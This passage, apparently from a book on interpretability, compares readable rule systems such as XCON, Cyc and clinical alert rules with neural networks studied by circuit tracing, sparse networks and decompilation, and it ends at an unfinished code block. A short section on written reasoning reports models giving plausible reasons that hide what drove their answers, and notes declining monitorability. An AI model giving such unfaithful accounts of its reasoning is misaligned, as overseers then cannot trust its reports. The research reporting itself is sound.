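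XCON was unusual in reaching daily use. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a system that turned astronomers' proposals into detailed parameters for planning observations, and calls it one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor) says a major problem in maintaining large rule bases is that developers usually don't specify clearly what a rule does, which makes the rule hard to understand or modify.

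### How developers reorganised the rules

DEC responded with RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier, and began rewriting XCON in it. According to an outside account, *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993), DEC's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so DEC divided the rules into modules and let each maintainer specialise.

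Modules help because they leave fewer pairs of rules to check for interactions. Suppose 6,200 rules are split into 62 modules of 100, and rules affect each other only within a module. The number of pairs to check drops from 19 million to about 307,000, close to the figure for the original prototype, even though the notation and the number of rules stay the same. In practice, modules have to communicate, so the reduction depends on keeping the connections between them few and visible.

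PROSE, a similar system that Wright's team built for AT&T's telephone equipment, mostly used statements about what a valid product looks like, rather than rules that trigger actions. One kind of shelf, for example, had seven slots that two types of circuit board shared, so the maximum number of one type was seven minus the number of the other. Such statements are true whatever order the program reads them in. The same statements could generate a configuration or check one that a customer had drawn up, and the software flagged many contradictions before anyone used the system.

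The team reports that product experts could understand these statements with a little help, and often caught mistakes while reading them. The products changed quickly, in some cases nearly as fast as DEC's. But this is the developers' own account of a fairly new system, so it is little evidence of how PROSE would age. The language was also deliberately limited. It couldn't express negation or a true "or", partly to keep the reasoning computationally manageable, and the team found that it rarely needed them.

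A third approach leaves old rules unchanged. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) reviews a method developed to maintain medium and large rule bases. When the system gets a case wrong, an expert attaches an exception to the rule responsible. Suppose the lender from the first chapter decides that rule 1 shouldn't cover recently bankrupt applicants. The exception applies only when rule 1 does, so it can't change a decision made by rule 2. But if rule 2 needs the same exception, someone has to add it again.

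### Cyc and its special-purpose reasoners

The largest attempt to write knowledge down by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Lenat wanted to give a computer common sense, such as knowing that a person can't be in two places at once or that a glass of water should stay upright. After several decades, Cyc had tens of millions of statements in a formal language.

Lenat and his colleagues found that one general method of deduction was far too slow for this amount of knowledge. A question about whether two meetings overlapped could set off a long search through axioms about time, although comparing the start and end times would answer it at once. So they wrote special-purpose reasoners, each with shortcuts for one kind of problem. By Lenat's account, there were eventually more than a thousand of them. Cyc therefore has two levels, an expressive logic in which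 people read and write statements, and the data structures that the reasoners use for speed.

Cyc can still support a conclusion with a chain of statements, each of which a person can read. But to find out why it reached this conclusion and missed another, an engineer may have to know which reasoners ran and what they skipped. Reading the statements is therefore no longer enough to give what Creel calls functional transparency, which is knowing which algorithm the system carries out. The developers also divided the statements into contexts, so that a claim about vampires in fiction needn't contradict a claim about biology. This is another form of modularity, and a reader has to know a statement's context to know what follows from it.

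Cyc has been a private company's product for most of its history, and outsiders have published few evaluations of it. It is good evidence that a symbolic knowledge base can grow enormous, but weaker evidence about how well anyone understands one that large.

### A readable rule that stopped working

Hospitals now use rules every day in clinical decision support, software that shows doctors alerts and reminders. Most of these rules are short and separate from one another, so they avoid much of XCON's difficulty, but they can still fail without anyone noticing.

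Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, studied four cases at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. A rule reminded doctors to test the thyroid of any patient who had been taking the drug for at least a year. The rule identified amiodarone by an internal number in the hospital's list of medications. Someone changed that number but nobody updated the rule, so the rule didn't produce alerts for patients who started the drug after the change.

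Reading the rule wouldn't have revealed the fault. Its logic was correct and its purpose was clear to any doctor, but its symbol for amiodarone no longer identified patients who were starting the drug. This is an example of the grounding problem from the first two chapters. The label made it worse, because a reader who saw the drug's name had no reason to check the underlying number. An engineer who thought to compare the rule with the medication list could have found the fault.

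According to ThinkReliability, a consultancy that analysed the case, the failure lasted from 2009 until February 2013. It would have been hard for doctors to notice. Patients whose records still held the old number presumably kept triggering alerts, so the total would have fallen gradually, and a doctor who doesn't receive a reminder has no way of knowing that one was due. Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected* reports that the researchers discovered the problem by chance, during a demonstration. They then checked how all 201 alerts were firing and found three more malfunctions.

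In another of these cases, a rule about screening children for lead stopped working after someone accidentally edited it. That fault was in the rule itself, so a careful reader could in principle have found it. The other faults came from a software upgrade, which set off many false alerts, and from an error in an outside drug classification system, which led to recommendations of aspirin and similar drugs for patients already taking one.

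The researchers also surveyed hospital information chiefs, and 93% of those who replied had experienced a malfunction. The survey was preliminary, and people who had experienced one may have been more likely to reply. But Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar faults across organisations and record systems. Recurring causes included software upgrades and changes to codes. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases involving how a patient receives a drug. A common cause was a list of routes that included some by which a drug doesn't reach the whole body, so a rule meant for tablets and injections might respond to an ointment.

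The Boston researchers found the three further faults by tracking how often alerts appeared and investigating unusual changes. One could monitor a neural network in the same way. Once the researchers suspected a particular rule, being able to read it probably made the fault much easier to diagnose and repair than it would have been in a network, but readability didn't help them work out which rule to suspect.

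### Rudin's case for small models

All of these systems were large or depended on something large, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that many important decisions don't require a large model. In her 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she disputes the common assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate. She finds that simple models often do about as well as neural networks or large ensembles of trees when the data are structured, that is, when they form a table of inputs that each have a clear meaning.

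Her main example is recidivism, or whether someone who has been arrested will be arrested again. American courts have used a commercial tool called COMPAS for this, which can draw on more than 130 facts about a person and whose formula is secret. Rudin sets beside it a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
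2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that COMPAS was correct about 65% of the time in Broward County, while a linear model using only age and the number of previous convictions was correct about 67% of the time. A more flexible statistical model with seven inputs did no better than COMPAS.

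In this example, a secret and complicated tool had no visible advantage in accuracy, but that doesn't show that rules can match neural networks in general. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner won't publish it, and nobody has shown it to be a neural network. The four rules also have a grounding problem, because they predict arrests, and the police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime or watch every neighbourhood equally closely. A judge who reads "arrest" as "crime" will misunderstand the rules, even though they are very easy to read.

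Such a simple model does well partly because the outcome is hard to predict from the available facts. If 100 people have identical records and 65 of them are arrested again, the best any model can do is predict an arrest for all 100 and be wrong about 35. A single rule can do this, and adding parameters can't improve on it without more information.

### Many equally good models

Rudin gives a more general argument based on what statisticians call the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose accuracy on a given dataset is within some small margin of the best. If the set is large and varied, it will probably include a model that people can understand.

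Later work tested parts of this argument. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr found a useful sign that a simple and accurate model exists for a dataset: several quite different learning methods perform about equally well on it. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova and colleagues argue that noisy outcomes tend to make the Rashomon set larger as a share of all the models considered. This fits the recidivism example and supports the suggestion by one of Wentworth's commenters that simple models do best on noisy data.

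*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Rui Xin and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that finds every small decision tree that performs close enough to the best one. People can then choose among these trees on other grounds, such as by rejecting those that use gender.

But having many good models also complicates explanation. One tree may reject a borrower because of a missed payment, while another, equally accurate overall, may approve the same borrower because of a long employment record. Each tree is a faithful explanation of its own decision, but it doesn't show why the lender chose that tree. The lender may have just run one program and accepted the first result. Neural networks have the same problem, since retraining one can produce a different network of similar accuracy, though with small trees people can at least see the alternatives.

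### Where do compact models match networks now?

The strongest form of the argument about tables has become harder to defend because neural networks have improved at handling tabular data. For years, boosted trees were the usual choice for such data. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables to make predictions about new tables without further training. On datasets with up to 10,000 rows, it did better on average than the strongest earlier methods. In classification, it took a few seconds to outperform a combination of methods that the researchers had tuned for four hours.

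*TabArena* (2025), by Nick Erickson and colleagues, is a continually updated comparison of methods for tabular data. Its first results were more mixed. Boosted trees remained strong, but neural networks caught up when researchers gave them more computing time and combined several of them. Pretrained models like TabPFN did best on smaller datasets.

Most of these leading methods are hard to read. A boosted model is built from logical trees, but often hundreds of them, and combining even tiny trees can make a decision hard to explain, for the reasons given in the third chapter. Compact models don't usually come first in these rankings, but the rankings don't measure how much accuracy a hospital or lender would lose by using a short rule list. The loss may be large on one dataset and almost nothing on another. Rudin claimed that it is often small, and the best way to find out is to try a small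 model before adopting a large one.

Compact programs can also do well at some planning and scheduling problems. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic test selects the versions that work best. It produced a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, based on how much of a machine's free memory and processing power each job would use. The company reported that the formula recovered 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. It chose the formula over a neural network trained for the same task, partly because engineers could read and debug the formula and predict its behaviour. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but the formula had been in use for over a year.

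The conditions were favourable, however, because a few numbers described each job and machine, and a computer could test every proposed formula in simulation. A photograph has millions of pixel values, and no single value shows whether the picture contains a tree. People have tried since the 1960s to write rules for recognising ordinary objects, but no compact set of rules performs nearly as well as a trained network. Rudin's own proposals for images still use networks, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures so that a person can see which comparison led to the answer. The features that make two parts count as similar still come from training.

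Open-ended language is similar. The systems that can hold a conversation on any subject, summarise a contract or translate between dozens of languages are all built around neural networks. Even the much narrower task of judging whether a text is positive or negative is hard to describe in a few simple rules, which is why the untrained networks of Mehta and colleagues used a long list of word patterns. A longer list would probably catch more cases but be harder to check.

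So far, the tasks where compact symbolic models compete tend to have meaningful inputs, a procedure that people can describe, or outcomes too noisy for extra detail to help. The second chapter's argument about equal capability applies mainly to other tasks.

### Why large programs remain usable

Game engines are one of the examples from Wentworth's critics. People use and repair them even if nobody understands all of the code, so being too large for one person to understand doesn't by itself make a system opaque in practice.

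Modularity is one reason a large program can stay readable. A programmer who adds a crate to a game gives the physics module the crate's shape and weight, and the module returns the crate's position as it falls. The programmer doesn't need to know how the module detects collisions. If crates start sinking through floors, an engineer can test the physics module separately from the sound and graphics. Individual rules in XCON could be just as readable, but they responded to a shared record, so engineers couldn't rely on boundaries between modules until DEC introduced them.

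Documentation also helps keep large systems readable. Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, has tens of millions of lines of code. Its developers keep a list of who is responsible for each part and a history of changes, each with a message about its purpose. An engineer who finds a strange condition can look up who added it and often why. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline had no such explanation. One sentence about children's teeth would have answered the question from Clancey's student without changing the logic.

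Comments and modules help only up to a point. The computer doesn't run comments, so nothing forces people to update them, and an outdated comment can mislead a reader as easily as one of McDermott's wishful names. Modules can also depend on each other in ways people overlook. The amiodarone rule and the medication list were sensibly in separate parts of the hospital's software, but a number connected them, and nobody was keeping track of that dependency.

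Notation still has some effect on readability. MYCIN could answer HOW and WHY questions because its steps were explicit rules that a program could record and translate, and the designers of PROSE could catch contradictions automatically because they had chosen a restricted language. But XCON's maintainers struggled even though it also used explicit rules. How readable these systems stayed seems to depend more on how many parts could affect one another and on whether someone had recorded what each part was for.

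Training doesn't normally produce modules or explanations. It adjusts all of a network's weights together to improve the output, with no reason to keep the parts separate, and there is no author to ask about a particular weight. A program that learned millions of logical rules in the same way would have the same two problems. People added modules and explanations to handwritten systems because they needed to work together, and sometimes, as at DEC, they did so only after years of trouble.

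Authorship is also becoming a less reliable guide, because language models now write much ordinary software. Their code has functions, comments and sensible names, so it looks as if its author could explain it. But the comment beside a strange condition may be a plausible guess at the reason for it, and there may be no colleague who remembers the decision. An engineer who inherits such a program can still read and test each part, but is in much the same position as Clancey's students when trying to find out why it is there.

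## How much of a trained neural network can be read?

A trained network has no comments and no author to ask, so researchers must work out what its parts do by studying them. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internal computation, aims to do this. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a recent survey, describes a three-step cycle. Researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal, for example by changing a part and checking whether the output changes as expected. If the test fails, they revise the division or the proposal and try again.

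Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so individual neurons usually don't work well as symbols.

### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for these mixtures is superposition. A feature is something the network represents, such as "this text is in French". A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across several neurons, and the directions overlap.

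Suppose a network has only two neurons for three features:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Prices | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If we plot the rows as arrows, they point in three directions, 120 degrees apart. Neuron 1 has the same value for French and for prices, so neither name fits it. But a neuron in the next layer can detect French by computing −0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2. The result is about 1 when only French is present and about −0.5 when only trees or only prices are present. If the detector outputs 0 for negative results, it responds to French alone. Similar detectors work for trees and prices.

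The detectors become less accurate when features appear together. For a French text about trees, we add the first two rows and get 0.5 and 0.87. The detectors for trees and French each give 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the rows add up to zero, so the network can't distinguish the text from one with none of them. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once, which is probably true of most text.

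A programmer who needs a third symbol can declare a third variable. The three directions in this network have clear meanings, but a researcher won't find them by inspecting one neuron at a time.

### Finding features with a sparse dictionary

Researchers don't know the directions in advance. A common way to look for them is a sparse autoencoder, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on a large amount of text and record the activity of one layer.
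2. Train a second network to rebuild each recording by adding up entries from a dictionary of directions. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons.
3. Penalise the second network for inaccurate rebuilding and for using many entries at once.
4. For each entry, collect the passages where it is most active and look for what they have in common.

If most passages had only one of the three features, this method should recover the three directions in the table. But the pattern 0.5 and 0.87 could be trees and French together, or a fourth feature, "French text about trees", whose direction is exactly opposite to that of prices. Both descriptions rebuild the pattern perfectly. The penalty in step 3 favours the single entry, even if the rest of the network uses trees and French separately. The entries are therefore only candidates for the features the network uses.

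In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool called a transcoder. It learns to reproduce what part of a layer does to its input, so it can replace that part. They trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Around a hundred features are active for each token (a word or part of a word).

### From features to circuits

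To find out how the features produce an answer, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph for one prompt, whose links show how much each active feature contributes to later ones. The strength of a link is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second. To make these contributions add up exactly, they hold some of the model's other calculations fixed.

The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku computing 36 + 59 had several parallel paths. One used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The others estimated the size of the total, with some features responding to sums near 92. Combining the paths gives 95.

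The final-digit path needs an intermediate step because a single feature can't reliably detect sums of 5, for example, directly from the two numbers. Its input would be a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because each pair of sums uses the same four contributions. If the feature were active for both correct sums, it would also have to be active for at least one of the wrong ones. The model's intermediate step uses features for particular combinations, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9".

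A graph is only a hypothesis about the model, so the researchers tested it with interventions. They reversed the activity of the features for the final 6 and let the later layers run. If the graph is right, this should disrupt the final digit but leave the size estimate mostly intact. As predicted, the model answered 98, changing the last digit but not the tens digit.

The interventions support the claim that there are separate paths, but the exact arithmetic within them is less certain. The 8 is what we would get by adding 9 to itself, as if the model had replaced the 6 with a second 9. But when the researchers reversed the features for the 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to itself would have given.

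### What the graphs leave out

The addition example is one of the clearer cases. A stricter test is to replace the original parts with the transcoder throughout the model and see whether the output stays the same. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the best version chose the same next token as the original for 50% of a varied set of prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts that the original model answered correctly but without great confidence, so the figure might be higher on easier text.

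The graph for a single prompt reproduces the model's output exactly, but only because the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in as unexplained nodes. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features work as the graph suggests, so the interventions are needed to test that.

Even for a short prompt, a graph can have millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. The remaining graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so they group similar features by hand to make a diagram that people can follow.

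The graphs also don't explain attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information from one word to another. They show what information moved but not why. For example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" seemed to have little influence. The researchers suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended. Their interventions also hold attention fixed, so they can't reveal a mistake about that part of the mechanism.

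Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, says it gives satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts. The figure is second-hand, and "satisfying" is a matter of judgment. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the method's graphs "(partially) reveal" the model's steps. Outsiders can now check some of this work, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations.

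A single diagram for all prompts, like a listing of a program's rules, would be more useful. Ameisen and colleagues tried reading the weights between features directly, but many strong connections linked features that are never active together. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games had no clear relation to games. The researchers had to use records of which features were active together to find the meaningful connections. In the lender's policy, by contrast, we can see from the text alone that rule 2 depends on the guarantor.

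### Networks trained with few connections

Another approach is to train a network to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI set all but the largest weights to zero throughout training. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This limits how many parts can affect each other, much as modules did for XCON's rules.

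The networks learned to predict Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well with the rest of the network frozen at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

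The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention component uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single. This procedure is almost as easy to state as a rule in MYCIN.

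The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes. The network's task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another list. The circuit averaged a bracket signal over all the preceding text and chose two if the average was high enough, rather than counting the brackets. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the network to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They could also make it use too many by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. Ordinary networks of similar ability also closed long nested lists with too few brackets.

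The researchers found failures by reading the mechanism, which is good evidence that they understood it. People in the capture-the-flag experiments often missed such counterexamples, even though they had the complete specification.

But the researchers studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would probably be hard to find without knowing its task in advance. The networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think these networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and accept that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

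*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines such networks one weight at a time. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had an identifiable meaning, far more than in ordinary networks. This is progress on decomposability. However, one weight can play different roles in different circuits, so a list of the weights' meanings would not yet explain how the whole network works.

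### Unspoken words inside a model

Some of a model's intermediate steps correspond to ordinary words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that make a model more likely to output a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the score of every word in the model's vocabulary, then averaged the effects over a thousand prompts to find those that hold across contexts. They can use these averages to list the words that best match the model's activity at any point.

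One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated step, replacements like this produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

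The direction for "spider" might have contained some of the direction for "8". To check this, the researchers also replaced the answers directly. Replacing the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers than replacing the answer did, which suggests that the model used the intermediate word to work out the answer.

They also tested whether different calculations use the same representation. If so, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 replacements worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Replacements worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or its representation of them may not match the directions for single words.

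These words account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. They matter more than that figure suggests, because replacing them often changes the model's answer, but much of its computation doesn't depend on them. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal word "Spanish" with "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, although someone reading only the internal words would have expected French.

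A list of words also doesn't show how the words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a fact, a question or a mistake, whereas a logical rule states the relation. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of some of the lists. They think the method could help people monitor models for dangerous plans, but they don't claim it would be sufficient, partly because a well-practised behaviour might not use these words.

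### When more than one explanation fits

The pattern for a French text about trees had two equally good descriptions, and whole circuits have similar ambiguities. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) argue that the field has no precise definition of a valid interpretation. They cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms and that several circuits can fit one algorithm. So even when an explanation passes the available tests, researchers may have missed another that would also pass. Searching all the alternatives is impractical in a large network, for reasons given in the third chapter.

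Sun and Toneva study the easier question of whether two networks work the same way. One of their tasks is to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. A program can sort the list and compare it with the correct order, or it can look for duplicates. Both methods always give the same answer, so we can't tell them apart from their outputs.

Researchers wrote six transformers by hand, four that sort and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. They compared the internal activity of pairs of networks. If two networks share a method, each should resemble the other about as closely as it resembles its own variants. On a scale where 1 means the comparison can't separate the two networks, different sorting networks scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting network and a counting network scored 0.01. So internal activity can reveal differences that outputs don't.

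They also tried this on trained language models with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Pairs of models within the GPT-2 family scored 0.73 on average and pairs within the Pythia family scored 0.92, but pairs from different families scored only 0.13. Earlier researchers had also found different circuits in the two families. An explanation of a small model may therefore apply to a larger model in the same family, which would save a lot of work, but researchers can't assume it applies to every model that does the same task.

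This method doesn't identify the algorithm the networks share or provide a way to choose between two descriptions of the same network. It also assumes that researchers have correctly identified the parts of each model that don't matter, since it creates variants by changing those parts.

### Who names the features?

McDermott's complaint about names also applies to features. Ameisen and colleagues labelled them mostly by hand, after looking at the text that activated them and the words they promoted. They sometimes started from automatically generated labels, but found human labels more reliable. One feature they grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. They included it because it contributed to the answer "basketball". That was reasonable for that prompt, but "Michael Jordan" would be a misleading name for the feature elsewhere.

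If we apply the renaming test and call the group F3107, the intervention still shows that reversing the group makes "basketball" less likely, but we lose the claim that it represents Michael Jordan. That claim needs separate evidence, such as whether the features respond to other descriptions of him and stay inactive for other athletes. An explanation can therefore be causally faithful, in the first chapter's terms, without being semantically faithful.

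Gurnee and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they choose their labels by calculation. A direction is labeled "spider" only if it makes the model more likely to output "spider". This connects the direction to a word but doesn't show that the model uses the word correctly. The label could be accurate even if the model confused spiders with scorpions.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the most readable thing they produce, but it doesn't by itself remove the need to study their internal activity. It is output from the same network, so we have to test whether it accurately reflects how the network reached its answer.

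Sometimes the written steps clearly matter. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the internal words they had found in a model, it lost much less of its ability to solve maths problems if it could write out its working. It seems to have used its written working to store results that it would otherwise have had to keep internally.

The text can also leave out a calculation entirely. The same researchers asked a model to work out 3² − 2 without writing it out, while copying a sentence about a painting. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared among the internal words, but the text contained only the sentence about the painting. Written reasons can also be misleading. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions where the answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, and wrote plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

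These were much older models, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability, or how well people can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. The reasoning may have become less faithful, or the model may just have written less of it down.

### Would an equally capable alternative be easier?

Given these difficulties, it is natural to look for a different kind of AI. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in 2023, argues that this is probably a mistake. It makes three main claims:

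- General intelligence may require huge numbers of simple connected units. Both evolution and AI researchers have had far more success with such systems than with anything else.
- Among the systems of this kind that we know are possible, artificial networks are the easiest to study. Brains work with pulses that arrive at different times, and simply measuring the strength of a connection can be a major project.
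- Networks are hard to understand mainly because of what they learn. Any system that predicted all human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to represent most of what people write about, so it would be complicated whatever its form.

The second claim is persuasive, because researchers can copy a network, record all its activity, change one number and run it again. The experiments in this chapter depend on being able to do this. The first claim is weaker, because a long record of failure doesn't show that nobody will ever succeed.

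The third supports Wentworth's view that we should compare systems of equal ability, but the results from sparse networks suggest that this view is too strong. Gao and colleagues compared networks that had learned from the same kind of code and predicted it about equally well, and the sparse ones had circuits 16 times smaller. The subject matter can't explain that difference, so the form of the network must matter too. But the sparse networks needed far more computation, so the essay may still be right that no easier alternative is practical at present.

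### What the author of a rule system already knows

A researcher has to discover many things about a network that someone who writes rules knows from the start, even if the author is sometimes wrong about them:

- **The parts.** The author has a list of symbols. The researcher has to choose between neurons, directions and dictionary entries, and two dictionaries may divide the same activity differently.
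- **Their meanings.** The author chose what each symbol should mean. The researcher has to infer meanings from examples and interventions.
- **The connections that matter.** A rule names the symbols it uses. In a network, the researcher has to separate useful connections from those that never affect a real case.
- **The method.** The author chose how the program applies its rules. The researcher has to work out what procedure the network's arithmetic carries out.
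- **The scope.** The author knows which cases a rule is supposed to cover. A circuit that explains one prompt may play no part in a similar one.
- **The reason.** The author of a rule may remember why it is there. For part of a network, there may be no reason except that it reduced the error during training.

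## Can a neural network be rewritten as a program or as rules?

Decompilation means translating a trained network into a program that a person can read. It would give researchers much of what the author of a rule system already knows. An exact translation is always possible. For example, the second loan network became three rules in an earlier chapter. But for most networks, the exact translation is too long to read, or its parts are no easier to interpret than neurons.

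### Listing every case

Many networks use ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs, or 0 if that sum is negative. A unit is "on" if its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is a single weighted sum of the network's inputs, so we can replace the network with a list of cases, one for each combination of on and off units.

Suppose a network has inputs x and y and two ReLU units. One computes x − y, the other computes y − x, and the output adds the results. The list is:

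1. If x is greater than y, output x − y.
2. If y is greater than x, output y − x.
3. If they are equal, output 0.

The rules make it clear that this network measures the gap between two numbers. The two units can't both be on, so one of their four on/off patterns never occurs.

A network with n units can have up to 2^n on/off patterns. For 50 units that is about 10^15 cases, and reading one per second would take around 36 million years. The number is sometimes much smaller. If the 50 units are in one layer and the network has only two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 50 lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions. With 50 or more inputs, all 2^50 patterns are possible.

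Schmitt (2026), in *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, tries to shorten the list by focusing on cases that help separate the two classes in the training data. Cases that contain no training examples, or examples of only one class, matter less. He then turns the weighted sums for the remaining cases into small logical formulas, rounding the weights. In his example with two attributes, one case has a weight of 6 for "the first attribute without the second" and −8 for "neither", which is fairly easy to understand. But the method needs a separate input for every combination of attributes, so ten attributes require 1,024 inputs and 30 require over a billion. It also works only for networks with a single layer of ReLU units.

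### Transformers as sentences of logic

For transformers, the exact translation can be one logical sentence that covers texts of every length. First-order logic can describe positions in a text, such as an "a" with a "b" right after it. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), first-order logic is enough for transformers with hard attention, a simplified kind that picks out particular positions. It is too weak for ordinary attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions.

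Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, use a logic that can also state that something is true of at least half of the positions. One of their examples describes a text made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

- At least half of the letters are a.
- At least half of the letters are b.
- No b comes before an a.

The text "aaaabbbb" satisfies all three conditions, "aaabbbbb" fails the first, and "baaaabbb" fails the third.

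Merrill and Sabharwal prove that for every transformer with limited precision, some sentence in this logic gives the same yes/no answer as the transformer on every text. Limited precision means that the number of digits in the transformer's arithmetic grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. Some growth is necessary because, with a fixed number of digits, attention spread evenly over a long enough text would round to zero.

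This theorem limits what transformers can compute, but the logical sentence may be long, and its parts may mean nothing to us. The same paper shows that a transformer's whole computation on a text reduces to dividing one whole number by another and reading one binary digit of the result. Logical formulas determine both numbers from the text. This description is exact, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of why the transformer gave its answer.

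Merrill and Sabharwal hoped that translating a network into their logic might help people interpret it, since each part of a sentence states a condition on the text, much like a question in a decision tree. They left this for others to explore. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, explain why such translations stay unreadable. They usually contain a separate formula for each dimension of the network's internal activity, and one dimension rarely means anything by itself. The translated formulas still contain the mixtures of features described in the previous chapter.

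### A programming language for transformers

Huang and colleagues translate transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language that Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer do:

- **Select** scores how relevant each position in the text is to each later one. For example, it can give a high score to the position just before.
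- **Aggregate** uses those scores to take a weighted average of some variable.
- **Element-wise operations** apply a function at each position separately.
- **Project** turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

A program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. This program finds the most frequent letter in a text:

```
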